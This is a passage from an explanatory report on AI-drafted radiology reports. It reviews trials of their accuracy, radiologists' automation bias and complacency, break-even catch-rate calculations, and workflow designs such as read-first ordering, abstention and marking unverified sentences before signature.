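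Other features of the pilot probably made the drafts look good. Half of them contained a human radiologist's findings with no errors added, which is better than can be expected of a real system. The comparison reports started from a template, which can also leave false sentences in a report. Four of the seven authors worked part-time for a2z Radiology AI, which develops drafting software. The team calls for a larger trial with real drafts.

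At Northwestern, radiologists rated 800 reports, half written from AI drafts and half without, and did not know which were which. The four-point scale ran from disagreement with most of the report to agreement with all of it. Neither the ratings nor the types of error identified, which included omissions, differed significantly between the two groups. This is reasonable evidence that drafts did not make reports much worse, but it is weaker evidence against a modest decline because the reviewers agreed only fairly well with each other. As a rough guide, if 4 percent of reports contained an important error, comparing two groups of 400 would probably reveal a rise to 9 percent but could easily miss a rise to 6 percent.

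Huang and colleagues also counted addenda that corrected an error. There were 17 among the reports with drafts and 16 among those without, or about 0.14 and 0.13 percent. But an error is corrected only if somebody notices it. Error rates are usually 3 to 5 percent, a range also given in *RadCLARE*, a paper on software that finds errors in reports. If Northwestern's rate was in that range, addenda corrected only about one error in 30. An error that came from a draft and looked plausible to everyone would be among the least likely to be corrected.

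The radiologists edited the drafts heavily rather than simply signing them. For a typical chest X-ray, they changed, added or deleted about 31 words for every 100 in the draft, and for other X-rays about 63. However, a radiologist can rewrite half the sentences to suit their own style and still miss that the draft calls an opacity "unchanged" when it has grown.

In the Chinese trial, five experienced radiologists rated the residents' reports from 1 to 5. Reports that started from a draft averaged 4.36, compared with 4.12 for the others, and their scores varied less, which suggests that the drafts helped prevent some of the worst reports. A majority of the five radiologists preferred the AI-assisted report for 54.3 percent of patients and the unassisted report for the other 45.7 percent.

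The drafts also changed what the residents diagnosed. Residents with drafts reported pneumonia in 52.4 percent of the 296 patients, and residents without drafts reported it in 36.1 percent of the same patients, a difference of about 48 patients. Bai and colleagues think the drafts gave residents the confidence to make a definite diagnosis, such as "bilateral bronchitis" instead of "possible bilateral bronchitis".

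That could be an improvement or automation bias. If residents are too hesitant, a firmly worded draft helps them commit to a correct diagnosis. If the model reports pneumonia too often, residents are adopting its false alarms. The experts scored residents with drafts slightly higher for agreement with the reference reports (4.30 against 4.14), which favours the first explanation. But the researchers acknowledge that the reference reports are imperfect, and the senior radiologist could have missed an error from a draft and left it in the reference. Comparing the pneumonia diagnoses with later scans or laboratory tests, draft by draft, would distinguish the two explanations better than an overall quality score.

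In *From Bench to Bedside*, a preprint on the same system, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe six radiologists and 297 patients and report nearly the same gap, 55.2 percent against 36.4. It is unclear how much the two groups of patients overlap, so this may not be independent confirmation.

The main analysis of the published trial also excluded patients who had earlier chest X-rays, so the drafts could not contain a false comparison with an earlier examination, like the "unchanged" opacity in the invented example. The results may not apply to hospital patients, who often have several earlier X-rays.

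Another experiment found a larger gain in detection, but its standard of truth is a problem. In *First Evaluation of AI-Assisted Preliminary Report Drafting in Abdomen–Pelvis CT*, Rajpurkar, Jindal and colleagues had seven radiologists report 50 scans each, switching every five cases between drafts and unaided reading. Each reader's starting condition was random. With drafts, readers reported 86 percent of the acute findings in the consensus, up from 63 percent without them, and reported hardly any more findings outside the consensus.

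Each reader was judged against a consensus of the other readers' reports, and some of those readers had worked from a draft of the same scan. If several accepted the same mistake, it could enter the consensus, and a reader who had interpreted the scan correctly without AI would then be counted as wrong. Agreement is therefore a poor way to detect over-reliance, because people who rely on the same draft agree with each other. Shared mistakes probably don't account for the whole 23-point gain, but nobody can tell how much of it is real without an independent standard. The readers also felt more confident and found the work less demanding with drafts, which could be because the drafts helped them or because they had stopped checking so carefully.

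### Getting faster with practice

Most of these studies only compare reports with and without drafts, so they can't show whether complacency grows with use. *Radiologist Interaction with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Preliminary Reports* (Hong et al., 2025) followed five radiologists through 756 chest X-rays in seven successive batches. Average reading time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds. The share of drafts the radiologists accepted unchanged rose from 54.6 to 60.2 percent, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*.

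Some of the speed that radiologists gain as they use AI drafts probably comes from skill. People are slow with any new software at first, and after a few hundred drafts a radiologist knows the model's stock phrases and usual mistakes. Radiologists may also stop making edits that only change the style. All of these changes would save time without letting more errors through.

But complacent readers would produce the same two trends, because they would look at the images for less time and accept more drafts, including wrong ones. A larger share of normal X-rays in the later batches could also raise acceptance, since readers accepted 68.9 percent of drafts for normal X-rays and 52.6 percent for abnormal ones. But that share would have to grow by about 34 percentage points to explain the whole increase, which seems unlikely.

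Looking only at the wrong drafts would help show whether readers became more skilled or more complacent. In either case, they would accept more correct drafts in the last batch than in the first, but only complacent readers would also accept more wrong ones. The researchers did not confidently favor either explanation. They wrote that growing acceptance "did not necessarily impact the diagnostic accuracy of the final reports", and they called for studies of whether long exposure to drafts changes how readily radiologists accept them.

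Radiologists might become complacent when AI finds nothing abnormal. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* followed 11 radiologists as they read 18,680 chest X-rays in 2021. They could see the output of commercial detection software, an older kind of AI, for two of the four months. When the software found nothing abnormal, seeing its result cut the average reading time from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds. When it found something, the time hardly changed (18.4 seconds without the result and 18.6 with it).

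The saving therefore came from X-rays on which the software found nothing abnormal. Saving time there is sensible because most of those X-rays probably are clear, but they also include every X-ray on which the software missed the only abnormality, where the radiologist most needs to search. If radiologists treat draft reports the same way, they will spend the least time on drafts that list no abnormality, whether or not those drafts are right. This is an inference, because the software in this study did not write reports.

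### Company results from November 2026

Aidoc released preliminary results for First Read, its investigational drafting software, on 30 November. Specialist radiologists reviewed more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases without knowing which reports had involved First Read. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) reports that the reviewers found discrepancies they judged likely to be clinically important in 2.4 percent of CT reports with First Read and 4.4 percent without it. For chest X-ray reports, the shares were 3.3 percent with First Read and 4.8 percent without it.

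These samples are larger than any the academic studies used to measure accuracy, and blinding the reviewers was the right choice. But if radiologists used First Read mainly for simple examinations, or if more careful radiologists were keener to try it, the reports that began as AI drafts would contain fewer discrepancies even if the software had no effect. Blinding doesn't correct for either possibility. Until Aidoc publishes an analysis that accounts for which cases got drafts, its result is promising but doesn't prove that the drafts reduced errors.

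Mosaic Clinical Technologies announced results from its internal research in the same month, based on 237,905 examinations that radiologists had already reported without AI. The company ran its models on the old images, and panels of radiologists judged findings without knowing whether they came from the draft or the original report. They rated 91.2 percent of the chest X-ray drafts as free of errors, compared with 83.0 percent of the original reports. For X-rays of the abdomen, bones and joints, they found a clinically significant error in 3.7 percent of drafts and 6.5 percent of original reports.

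No radiologist edited these drafts, so the comparison measures the quality of the drafts, not of the signed reports that would result. A radiologist who works from a draft might combine its strengths with their own and do better than the draft or the radiologist alone. They might also accept its mistakes and delete some of its correct findings. Because the panels reviewed cases in which the draft or the original report had flagged something, the comparison of detection would omit any abnormality that both had missed.

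Mosaic measured speed in actual use and found that efficiency rose by more than 27 percent on CT and by 31 percent on X-rays. It compared radiologists with their own earlier performance and included only those who had read at least 50 examinations with drafts, so the average would leave out anyone who found the drafts unhelpful and gave up early. The Northwestern team's smaller figure is more convincing because its study included a control group of radiologists who worked without drafts.

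### Why a good average can hide over-reliance

Apart from the small subgroup in the pilot, none of these results separates the reports that started from wrong drafts from all the others. A simple calculation shows why this matters. It treats each draft and each signed report as either right or wrong, and uses four rates:

- d is the draft's error rate, the share of drafts that contain an important error.
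- c is the catch rate, the share of wrong drafts that the radiologist corrects.
- s is the share of correct drafts that the radiologist spoils, for example by deleting a true finding.
- u is the unaided error rate, the share of reports that are wrong when the radiologist works without AI.

With a draft, the error rate of signed reports is

d(1 − c) + (1 − d)s.

d(1 − c) is the share of reports in which a wrong draft gets through, and (1 − d)s is the share in which the radiologist introduces an error into a correct draft. Drafts improve average accuracy when the sum of the two is below u.

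Suppose that u is 4 percent, in the middle of the range in *RadCLARE*, and that s is 0.5 percent. If 10 percent of the drafts are wrong, 1,000 examinations come with 100 wrong drafts and 900 correct ones. The radiologist spoils 4 or 5 of the correct ones. An unaided radiologist would make 40 errors, so a radiologist who works from the drafts can miss no more than about 35 of the wrong ones to break even. That requires catching about 65 percent of them.

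Now suppose that only 3 percent of the drafts are wrong, or 30 in 1,000 examinations. Average accuracy improves even if the radiologist catches none of these and introduces errors into 5 correct drafts, because the total is 35 errors instead of 40.

The break-even catch rate rises quickly as drafts get worse, from about 30 percent when 5 percent of drafts are wrong to 82 percent when 20 percent are wrong. If radiologists rarely introduce errors into correct drafts, the rate is about 1 − u/d, so it depends on how the draft's error rate (d) compares with the radiologist's own (u).

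Both rates have to use the same definition of an error. The review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes a large chest X-ray study in which readers judged that 18.5 percent of AI preliminary reports and 17.8 percent of the radiologists' own reports had missed a finding. Those rates are nearly equal, but setting d to 18.5 percent while leaving u at 4 percent would make the drafts look much less accurate than the radiologists' own reports.

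For X-rays of the abdomen and the bones and joints, d is 3.7 percent and u is 6.5 percent in Mosaic's figures. With the same assumed s, radiologists who caught no wrong drafts would have an error rate of about 4.2 percent. Mosaic could therefore truthfully report a large improvement over unaided reading even if its radiologists had stopped checking the drafts.

Aidoc's result on CT could also reflect very different behaviour by radiologists. Suppose its 2.4 percent is the error rate of signed reports, and keep s at 0.5 percent. If 10 percent of the drafts were wrong, radiologists must have caught about 80 percent of them. If only 3 percent were wrong, they caught about 36 percent. The signed reports would be equally accurate on average in both cases, even though only the first group checked the drafts well.

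A department that goes from 40 errors to 35 has helped its patients overall, but the new errors still matter because they can affect different patients and many are avoidable. In the earlier example, where drafts are wrong 3 percent of the time, suppose the 30 examinations with wrong drafts are harder than usual, so that an unaided radiologist would get 10 of them wrong.

| Examinations | Errors without AI | Errors if the radiologist catches no wrong drafts |
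| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 with a wrong draft | 10 | 30 |
| 970 with a correct draft | 30 | 5 |
| All 1,000 | 40 | 35 |

The drafts prevent 25 errors among the 970 examinations and cause 20 among the other 30, in patients whose reports would have been correct if the radiologist had not seen the draft. If the radiologist had kept their own judgement on the 30 hard examinations while still benefiting from the correct drafts, the total would have been 15 errors, a reduction of 25 instead of 5.

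### The catch rate as a measure

In the same example, the radiologist would get 20 of the 30 hard examinations right without AI, or 67 percent. A catch rate below 67 percent therefore means that the wrong drafts are making the radiologist worse on those examinations. The break-even rate is the catch rate above which drafts help on average, and in this example it is zero. A department can be well above break-even and still have a serious problem with over-reliance.

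A catch rate needs to be compared with unaided reading of the same examinations. A rate of 50 percent would be poor if radiologists normally recognise 90 percent of those abnormalities, but quite good if they normally recognise 45 percent. The mammography experiment with experienced British readers included this comparison for cancers the software missed, but no study described here has published both figures for draft reports.

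The catch rate can also change when the drafts do. Suppose a hospital's drafts are wrong 10 percent of the time and its radiologists catch 80 percent of the wrong ones, so 2 percent of all reports contain an error that came from a draft. A new version of the software is wrong only 5 percent of the time, but after months of good drafts the radiologists check less and catch only half of the wrong ones. Now 2.5 percent of reports contain such an error, even though the software is wrong half as often. We don't know whether catch rates really fall this much, but a hospital shouldn't assume that the rate it measured with an old version still applies.

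The catch rate also depends on whether researchers count whole drafts or individual statements. If a draft contains two errors and the radiologist corrects only one, the draft counts as a failure, but the catch rate for statements is 50 percent. Counting drafts suits the break-even calculation, because one serious error left in a report can still harm the patient. Counting statements shows more precisely which errors get through. A change counts as a catch only if the new text is correct, since a radiologist may notice an error and replace it with another.

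A single catch rate can also combine errors that are easy to catch with errors that are hard to catch. Suppose readers catch 90 percent of false statements and 40 percent of missed findings. If a test contains equal numbers of each, the overall catch rate is 65 percent, just enough to break even in the example where 10 percent of drafts are wrong. If most errors in real drafts are missed findings, the catch rate in practice will be much closer to 40 percent.

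## Choosing a blank report or a draft, and when to show it

Hospitals can limit radiologists' over-reliance on wrong drafts by controlling whether and when drafts appear. The most permissive design shows the draft and lets the radiologist delete it. Stricter designs hide the draft until the radiologist asks for it or has recorded their own reading. The system can also withhold the draft when a case is out of scope or too uncertain.

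None of the draft studies described earlier measured whether radiologists let fewer errors through when they had the option of a blank report. The evidence on timing comes from studies of AI categories, checklists and written case descriptions, so applying it to draft reports is an inference.

### A draft that the radiologist can clear

In the simplest design, the radiologist opens an examination and finds the report already filled in, with a button to clear the text and dictate from scratch. *Harrison.ai Draft Report Generation*, a company blog post, describes a demonstration in which the software fills in the report for a routine chest X-ray, and the radiologist dictates one extra line and signs. The company presents the radiologist's job as reviewing the draft and making small changes.

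A button that clears the draft helps a radiologist who can see that it is poor. Starting again may be quicker than repairing the draft, and it removes the temptation to soften a wrong sentence instead of replacing it. But the button does little about anchoring, because the radiologist reads the draft before deciding to clear it. A radiologist who has read that an opacity is "unchanged" will still remember the word after deleting it. The button also doesn't help a complacent radiologist, who hasn't noticed anything wrong and so has no reason to press it.

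People also leave defaults unchanged, and nobody can tell afterwards why. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists filled in an online form about X-rays of dogs. For each of 33 possible findings, the form had a slider for its likelihood, which started at 0%, and a question about whether it was present, with "no" already selected. About three quarters of the sliders stayed at 0%. Most of the findings were absent, but the researchers could not tell whether the radiologists had judged them absent or hadn't bothered to move the slider. Similarly, a hospital cannot tell whether a radiologist agreed with an unedited draft sentence or just left it in.

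### A blank report with the draft on request

A department can make an empty report the default. The radiologist opens it, looks at the images and starts dictating, and can bring up the draft with a button. The Northwestern system comes close to this, although its radiologists could open the draft before looking at the images.

This design mainly addresses complacency. Radiologists who don't ask for the draft have to search the images themselves, and the default is their own reading rather than the AI's. It reduces anchoring only if they look at the images before they ask. Fogliato and colleagues summarise earlier experiments in which people had to request AI advice or wait for a slow program to load. These people relied on the AI less and performed better, but took longer. Such measures can also make people trust the AI less and be less willing to work with it. Much of this research used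 lay people rather than experts.

A busy radiologist may get into the habit of pressing the button as soon as the report opens, and the design then works like a default draft with one extra click. A hospital could detect this by logging how long the images were open before each request.

Radiologists might also ask for a draft only when they are unsure, but they may then see drafts mostly when they are easiest to sway. The trainees in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* rated mammograms and then saw AI output. They changed the category in 27.0 percent of readings when they had rated their confidence at 2 out of 5, and in 3.6 percent when they had rated it at 5. Unsure readers also have the most to gain from a correct draft, so whether this approach helps overall depends on how good the drafts are in difficult cases.

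### Why a normal template is not a blank report

A radiologist who declines a draft will often start from the department's normal template instead, which is also prefilled. In the invented chest X-ray example, a template with the line "No pneumothorax" would give the radiologist a false statement about the finding that the AI draft omitted.

A template can presumably anchor radiologists too, because it makes "normal" the starting point for every structure it mentions. It should cause less automation bias than text based on the images. There is little direct evidence on templates, but ordinary report text does mislead radiologists. *Let us talk about mistakes* (Sorantin, Grasser and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis of 656 delayed diagnoses in which over-reliance on the report of an earlier examination contributed to 12 percent. An earlier report probably influences radiologists more than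 a template does, because it describes the actual patient.

An AI draft and a template can have similar wording. Harrison.ai's drafts list the abnormal findings first and end with standard normal statements, much like those in a template. A department that offers a blank report should therefore say whether it means an empty page, a template of normal findings or a page with headings only. Headings such as "Lungs" and "Pleura" might be a good compromise, because they remind the radiologist what to look at without suggesting what the findings are.

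### Reading before the draft appears

In a read-first order, the radiologist looks at the images and types the findings into an empty box. For the invented case, a good entry would be "Left lower lung opacity, larger. Small right pneumothorax." The software saves the entry with a timestamp and then shows the draft, and the radiologist compares the two and writes the final report. This order prevents the draft from anchoring the first reading. It also works against complacency, because the radiologist has to search the images before there is AI text to agree with.

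The idea of reading the scan first is older than AI drafts. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, distinguishes a "second reader", software that the radiologist switches on after reading the scan, from a "concurrent reader", which shows its results during the reading. Sorantin and colleagues advise radiologists to form their own impression before looking at computer findings. According to AuntMinnieEurope, Pesapane's team in Milan also suggests documenting that impression. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in pathology, recommends an independent first read too. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns about automation bias and calls for more research on how people and AI interact.

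Some hospitals already have one person read the scan without AI and another review it with AI. In *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage*, residents on night shifts wrote preliminary reports on head CTs without seeing the AI results. A senior radiologist added those results when checking the report the next morning. The senior radiologist could therefore be anchored by either the resident's report or the AI results.

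A radiologist who must enter an impression before seeing the draft can get around this requirement by typing a perfunctory one, such as "no acute abnormality". A form prefilled with "no" makes this even easier. Asking two or three specific questions, such as whether there is a pneumothorax and whether the opacity has changed, would make it harder to unlock the draft without looking at the images, but would take more time.

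Radiologists can also learn the AI's answer before their first reading, because many hospitals use AI to move urgent examinations to the top of the worklist. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) points out that such an alert prevents a trainee from first evaluating the examination without knowing the AI's result. Hiding the draft does not make the first reading independent if the worklist has already flagged a pneumothorax.

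### What trials of the order have found

Fogliato and colleagues tested whether it matters if radiologists read an X-ray before seeing the AI's answers. Eleven veterinary radiologists saw each X-ray together with the answers, and eight others recorded a provisional diagnosis before the answers appeared. Everyone read the same 40 images. The AI gave each finding a score, and a red triangle marked findings that scored 60 percent or more.

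| Result | AI shown at once | AI shown after own reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of AI-flagged findings that readers reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Images on which readers found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

The accuracy differences are small, and with 19 readers they could be due to chance. Comparing findings just above and just below the 60 percent cut-off is more persuasive, since these findings should be about equally likely to be real. Readers who saw the AI at once reported 20 percent of the findings just below the cut-off and 48 percent of those just above it. In the read-first group, the share rose from 25 to 40 percent. The red triangle therefore influenced both groups, but the read-first group about half as much.

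The read-first group resisted the AI's mistakes largely by disregarding its advice. They changed only 70 of 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's, and kept their own about 95 percent of the time when the two differed. They also lost some of the AI's help, because it was more accurate overall than either group. On critical findings, which need immediate care, the two groups reported nearly the same share of what the AI had flagged (67 and 65 percent). The order mattered mostly for minor findings, perhaps because readers look hard for anything dangerous whatever the AI shows. The researchers added this analysis after seeing their main results, so it is only suggestive.

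Reopening a finished judgement takes effort and can be unpleasant. *The Devil's Advocate*, which describes an experiment with 30 experienced specialists in rehabilitation medicine, argues that late AI advice invites doctors to compare it with what they have just decided. If the advice contradicts their decision, it can feel like a challenge to their authority, especially for senior experts.

But readers in other experiments changed their minds far more often. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) moved about halfway from their own assessment towards the AI's, and they moved further under time pressure. In Milan, radiologists replaced a correct mammogram rating with the AI's wrong one in about a third of the altered cases. The veterinary radiologists may have changed so little partly because going back through a form of 33 findings is tedious. If so, the layout of the second step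 matters as much as the order.

Two experiments with physicians had conflicting results. In one, *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, physicians reasoned aloud as they made diagnoses. Those who received AI advice after making an initial diagnosis did best, followed by those who received it along with the clinical information, and those without AI did worst. The physicians who diagnosed first were also better at telling correct advice from incorrect, as a radiologist must do when a draft is wrong. The researchers attribute this to a more thorough look at the clinical information. But thinking aloud may make people more deliberate than they would be in a busy reading room.

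In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 American physicians to consult a customised chatbot before or after working through written cases. Physicians who used the AI from the start scored 85 percent, and those who answered first scored 82 percent. That difference could be due to chance, but the AI-first group scored significantly higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 percentage points. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so following its advice was usually wise, and the trial can't show much about protecting physicians from bad advice.

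In the same trial, 43 physicians were told to answer each case before consulting the AI, and six of them did not always follow the steps. Some pasted in the case without their own answers, even though a member of the research team was supervising. With everyone included, answering first took 57 seconds longer per case, which could be chance. Without those six, it took 92 seconds longer, and the difference was significant. Measurements that include people who skip the first step will therefore underestimate how much time a read-first order adds.

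Fogliato and colleagues found no difference in time. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, though readers ranged from about one minute to more than six. The thoracic imaging guide cites several studies of lung-nodule software in which concurrent reading was faster than reading first, often with slightly worse performance. Reading first probably takes longer, at least when people do it properly.

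Everett and colleagues instructed the chatbot to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers, which were in the same message. The transcripts suggested that those answers influenced its analysis anyway. A drafting system should therefore write its draft without access to the radiologist's first impression. Otherwise, the draft may repeat the radiologist's mistake and look like independent confirmation.

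### What residents did with a second look

The mammography study with trainees shows that a second look can correct a first reading or make it worse. Ten residents with 3 to 12 months of experience in breast imaging rated 223 breasts without AI. Four weeks later, they saw the images again with the AI's output and their own earlier ratings and confidence.

Residents changed the category in 216 of 2,230 readings (9.7 percent) after seeing the AI's output. Of these changes, 60.6 percent moved closer to the consensus of two expert radiologists and 37.0 percent moved further away. Exact agreement with the experts barely rose, from 46.6 to 47.6 percent. The more important gain was on breasts that the experts had placed in category 4 or 5, which usually leads to a biopsy. Residents put 72.0 percent of these in category 4 or 5 at first and 82.3 percent after seeing the AI's output, with no noticeable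 rise in false alarms.

It isn't clear how much of this the AI caused, because no group of residents took a second look without AI, and people sometimes correct themselves when they see an image again. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), an analysis of data from 227 radiologists, notes the same problem in one of its three designs, where AI appeared only at a second review of the same cases. The experts' consensus is also an opinion rather than a biopsy result.

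The residents' confidence rose in 372 readings and fell in 57, although more than a third of their changes in category moved them away from the experts' categories. Recording a first reading therefore does not stop radiologists from abandoning a correct reading for a wrong draft, but it does let a department count how often they do.

### How jurors judged one reading and two

Having radiologists read a scan before they see the AI draft might also affect how a court sees a mistake. In March 2026, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues published a mock-juror experiment in *Nature Health*. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, the researchers randomly assigned 282 people to read one of two versions of an invented malpractice case, in which a radiologist misses a brain bleed on a CT scan and the patient suffers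 irreversible brain damage.

In both versions of the scenario, the AI correctly flagged the scan as abnormal. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), nearly 75 percent of jurors (106 of 142) decided that the radiologist who read once had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53 percent (74 of 140) for the radiologist who read twice. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance. AJMC adds that the 53 percent figure is close to what the team had found in scenarios without AI.

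The result is about blame rather than accuracy, because the radiologist made the same mistake in both versions. The researchers say in AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* that reading twice should "theoretically" prevent anchoring and reduce automation bias, but their experiment did not test this.

It also covers a case in which the AI was right and the radiologist disagreed, whereas the main danger with drafts is that the radiologist accepts an AI error. According to AJMC, nobody knows whether a double read would reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality. A saved first impression could even count against a radiologist who recorded a pneumothorax, then saw a draft that omitted it and left it out of the signed report.

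The legal incentives may encourage over-reliance. In earlier experiments by the same team, jurors were less likely to blame a radiologist who had agreed with the AI. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that radiologists have reason not to disagree with AI because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". These findings apply mainly where lay jurors decide such cases. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) note in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that court-appointed experts determine liability in some legal systems.

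### When the system returns no draft

When the system abstains, the radiologist opens the examination and finds a blank report, ideally with a reason such as "No draft: patient under 18" or "No draft: image quality too low". They then read and dictate as they would without AI. If the system abstains where drafts are least reliable, it prevents anchoring and automation bias in those cases.

Out-of-scope cases are easier to identify, because fixed rules about age, body part or missing images can catch many of them. A system can also withhold a single statement. For example, it should not write that an opacity is unchanged if it has not received the earlier X-ray. Uncertain cases are harder, because the system has to estimate its own reliability and somebody has to set a confidence threshold. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* similarly recommends that software that sorts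 examinations leave every borderline case to expert radiologists.

A radiologist who is used to drafts that list abnormalities may wrongly read a blank report as "normal". The residents' behaviour gives some reason for concern, because when the mammography software reported no findings and a resident then changed the category, the new category was lower in 67 of 79 readings. "No findings" is a result, whereas a system that abstains has given none. If the two look alike on the screen, the radiologist may be falsely reassured, so the blank report needs a clear label.

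Abstention could also make radiologists too trusting of the drafts that remain. They may assume that the system would have withheld any doubtful draft, but a model can assign high confidence to a draft that is wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts are wrong and radiologists catch 80 percent of those, so 20 get through. The system then starts withholding the 200 drafts with the lowest confidence scores, including 50 of the wrong ones. If radiologists still catch 80 percent of the other 50, only 10 get through. But if they check less carefully and catch 60 percent, 20 still get through, and they will also make some errors of their own in the 200 reports they write from scratch.

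Withholding 200 drafts at random would remove only about 20 of the wrong ones. Abstention is better than withholding drafts at random only to the extent that the system can detect its bad drafts.

### What blank reports cost in time

AI drafts saved radiologists at Northwestern an average of 29.4 seconds per X-ray. At that rate, a radiologist who reports 100 studies a day saves 49 minutes. Starting 20 percent of the reports blank reduces that saving by about 10 minutes, to about 39 minutes.

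This calculation assumes that a draft saves the same time on every study, which is unlikely. The true cost depends on which reports start blank:

- Abstention withholds drafts mostly in difficult cases. The radiologist might have rewritten much of the draft there, so the loss is probably less than 10 minutes.
- A radiologist who reads a draft and then clears it has spent time on the draft as well as on the new report, so the loss could be more.
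- If the department assigns blank reports at random, as it might to test its safeguards, the loss should be close to the average.

If the Northwestern radiologists used drafts mainly for the studies where drafts helped most, providing drafts for every study would save less than 49 minutes, and radiologists would lose less time by starting from blank reports.

Requiring radiologists to record a first impression before they see the draft adds time to each study. If it adds 10 seconds, 100 studies take about 17 minutes longer, which leaves 32 of the 49 minutes that drafts save. If it adds 29.4 seconds, the whole saving is gone. A department could require the first impression on only 20 of the 100 studies, which would add just over 3 minutes at 10 seconds each. Radiologists who have stopped searching the images properly would lose more time than this because they would have to start again, but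 a department should want to give up time saved by inadequate searching.

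## Marking unverified text and checking it before signature

In an AI-drafted report, sentences the radiologist has checked look the same as sentences they have only skimmed. Reporting software can mark the AI's sentences until the radiologist confirms them, and it can run checks before it accepts a signature. Nobody seems to have published a trial of whether such marks help radiologists catch more errors, so the case for them rests on related experiments and on reasoning about how errors get missed.

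### One sentence from draft to signature

In the invented chest X-ray case, the draft contains the sentence "Opacity in the left lower lung, unchanged", although the opacity has grown. The sentence starts as unverified text, meaning that the AI wrote it and the radiologist has not yet confirmed it against the images. The radiologist can confirm, edit or reject it.

| State | What puts the sentence there | Possible display | At signature |
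| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unverified | The AI writes it | Grey text or square brackets | The radiologist has to deal with it first |
| Confirmed | The radiologist checks it against the images and accepts it | Ordinary black text | It stays in the report |
| Edited | The radiologist changes some of the words | Black for the new words, grey for the AI's remaining words | It stays once the radiologist has confirmed the remaining words |
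| Rejected | The radiologist deletes it | Struck through or hidden | It leaves the report, though a log may keep it |

The mark on an unverified sentence should clear only when the radiologist deliberately acts on that sentence. Scrolling past it or leaving it on the screen for 20 seconds shouldn't clear the mark, because a radiologist can do both without looking at the images.

A radiologist can edit a sentence without checking all of it. For example, they might change "left lower lung" to "left lower lobe" without checking the same sentence's claim about whether an opacity has grown. If the software treats any edit as confirmation, this change clears the mark from the whole sentence, even if the claim about growth is false. It would be safer to clear the mark only from the words that the radiologist typed.

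A confirmed sentence sometimes has to become unverified again. Suppose the radiologist confirms the impression, "Unchanged left lower lung opacity", and then corrects the findings to say that the opacity is larger. The impression now contradicts the findings, so it should be marked unverified again. The same should happen if an earlier X-ray reaches the system after the radiologist has confirmed a comparison.

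Hospitals also need to define what confirming means. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of official guidance on AI scribes, which draft medical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, finds that the guidance relies on clinicians to verify the notes but doesn't define verification consistently. In one document, clinicians are asked to confirm that the information is "true, accurate, and complete", while Manitoba's medical regulator tells doctors to "verify and validate" AI content. For a sentence in a draft report, a workable definition is that the radiologist has looked at the relevant part of the images, and at any earlier examination the sentence refers to, and agrees with every claim in it, although a click shows only that the radiologist says they have done so.

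### Colour, brackets, a banner or a separate pane

Colour is quick to see and adds no characters to the text, but it may disappear when someone copies the text into another program. Some radiologists can't easily tell red from green. Each colour also needs to have the same meaning in every program. The comparison screen in *Evaluating Generative AI as an Educational Tool for Radiology Resident Report Drafting* (2025) used green for text that a senior radiologist had added to a resident's draft and red for text they had removed. In another program green might mean "confirmed", and a radiologist who uses both could misread it.

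Square brackets around unverified text stay in place when the text is copied. They can also end up in the signed report if the software doesn't remove them, and they make a long draft tiresome to read.

A banner across the top of the report, such as "AI draft, not yet verified", is the easiest marker to build, but it gives the radiologist no information about any particular sentence.

Software can show the AI's sentences in a separate pane beside an empty report, and the radiologist moves across the ones they accept. Any sentence they ignore stays out of the report, unlike in a prefilled report, so this should help against false statements. But the radiologist also has to move every correct sentence, including routine negatives, and will soon want a button that moves them all at once, which would have the same effect as prefilling the report.

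### Why a permanent mark stops working

People stop noticing a signal that is always there and rarely matters, which psychologists call habituation. A banner is especially prone to this because a radiologist who reports 100 drafts a day sees the same banner 100 times, whether the draft is good or bad.

Marks on each sentence are more informative because they disappear as the radiologist works, so the remaining marks show what is left to check. But they can also lose their effect, because clearing them could easily become a reflex. If each of the 100 drafts has eight sentences and ten of the drafts contain one wrong sentence each, the radiologist clears 800 marks a day, and only one in 80 is on an error.

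The obvious remedy is to mark fewer sentences, but someone has to choose which. In the pilot by Acosta and colleagues, the software highlighted every abnormal finding, whether or not it was accurate. This draws attention to invented findings and wrong severities, but it leaves a false "No pneumothorax" unmarked, so it looks safer than the sentences around it. It might be better to mark abnormal findings, comparisons with earlier examinations, and the few negatives that would be dangerous if they were wrong for that patient, such as "No pneumothorax" after the placement of a central line. Marks could instead depend on the AI's confidence, but that has problems too.

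### What remains in the record

The signed report should have no text still marked as unverified. The radiologist is responsible for the whole report, and a ward doctor who saw a grey sentence among black ones wouldn't know whether to act on it. So before signature, the software has to ask the radiologist about each unverified sentence or leave it out. Turning grey text black at signing would be the worst solution, because it would make unchecked text look checked.

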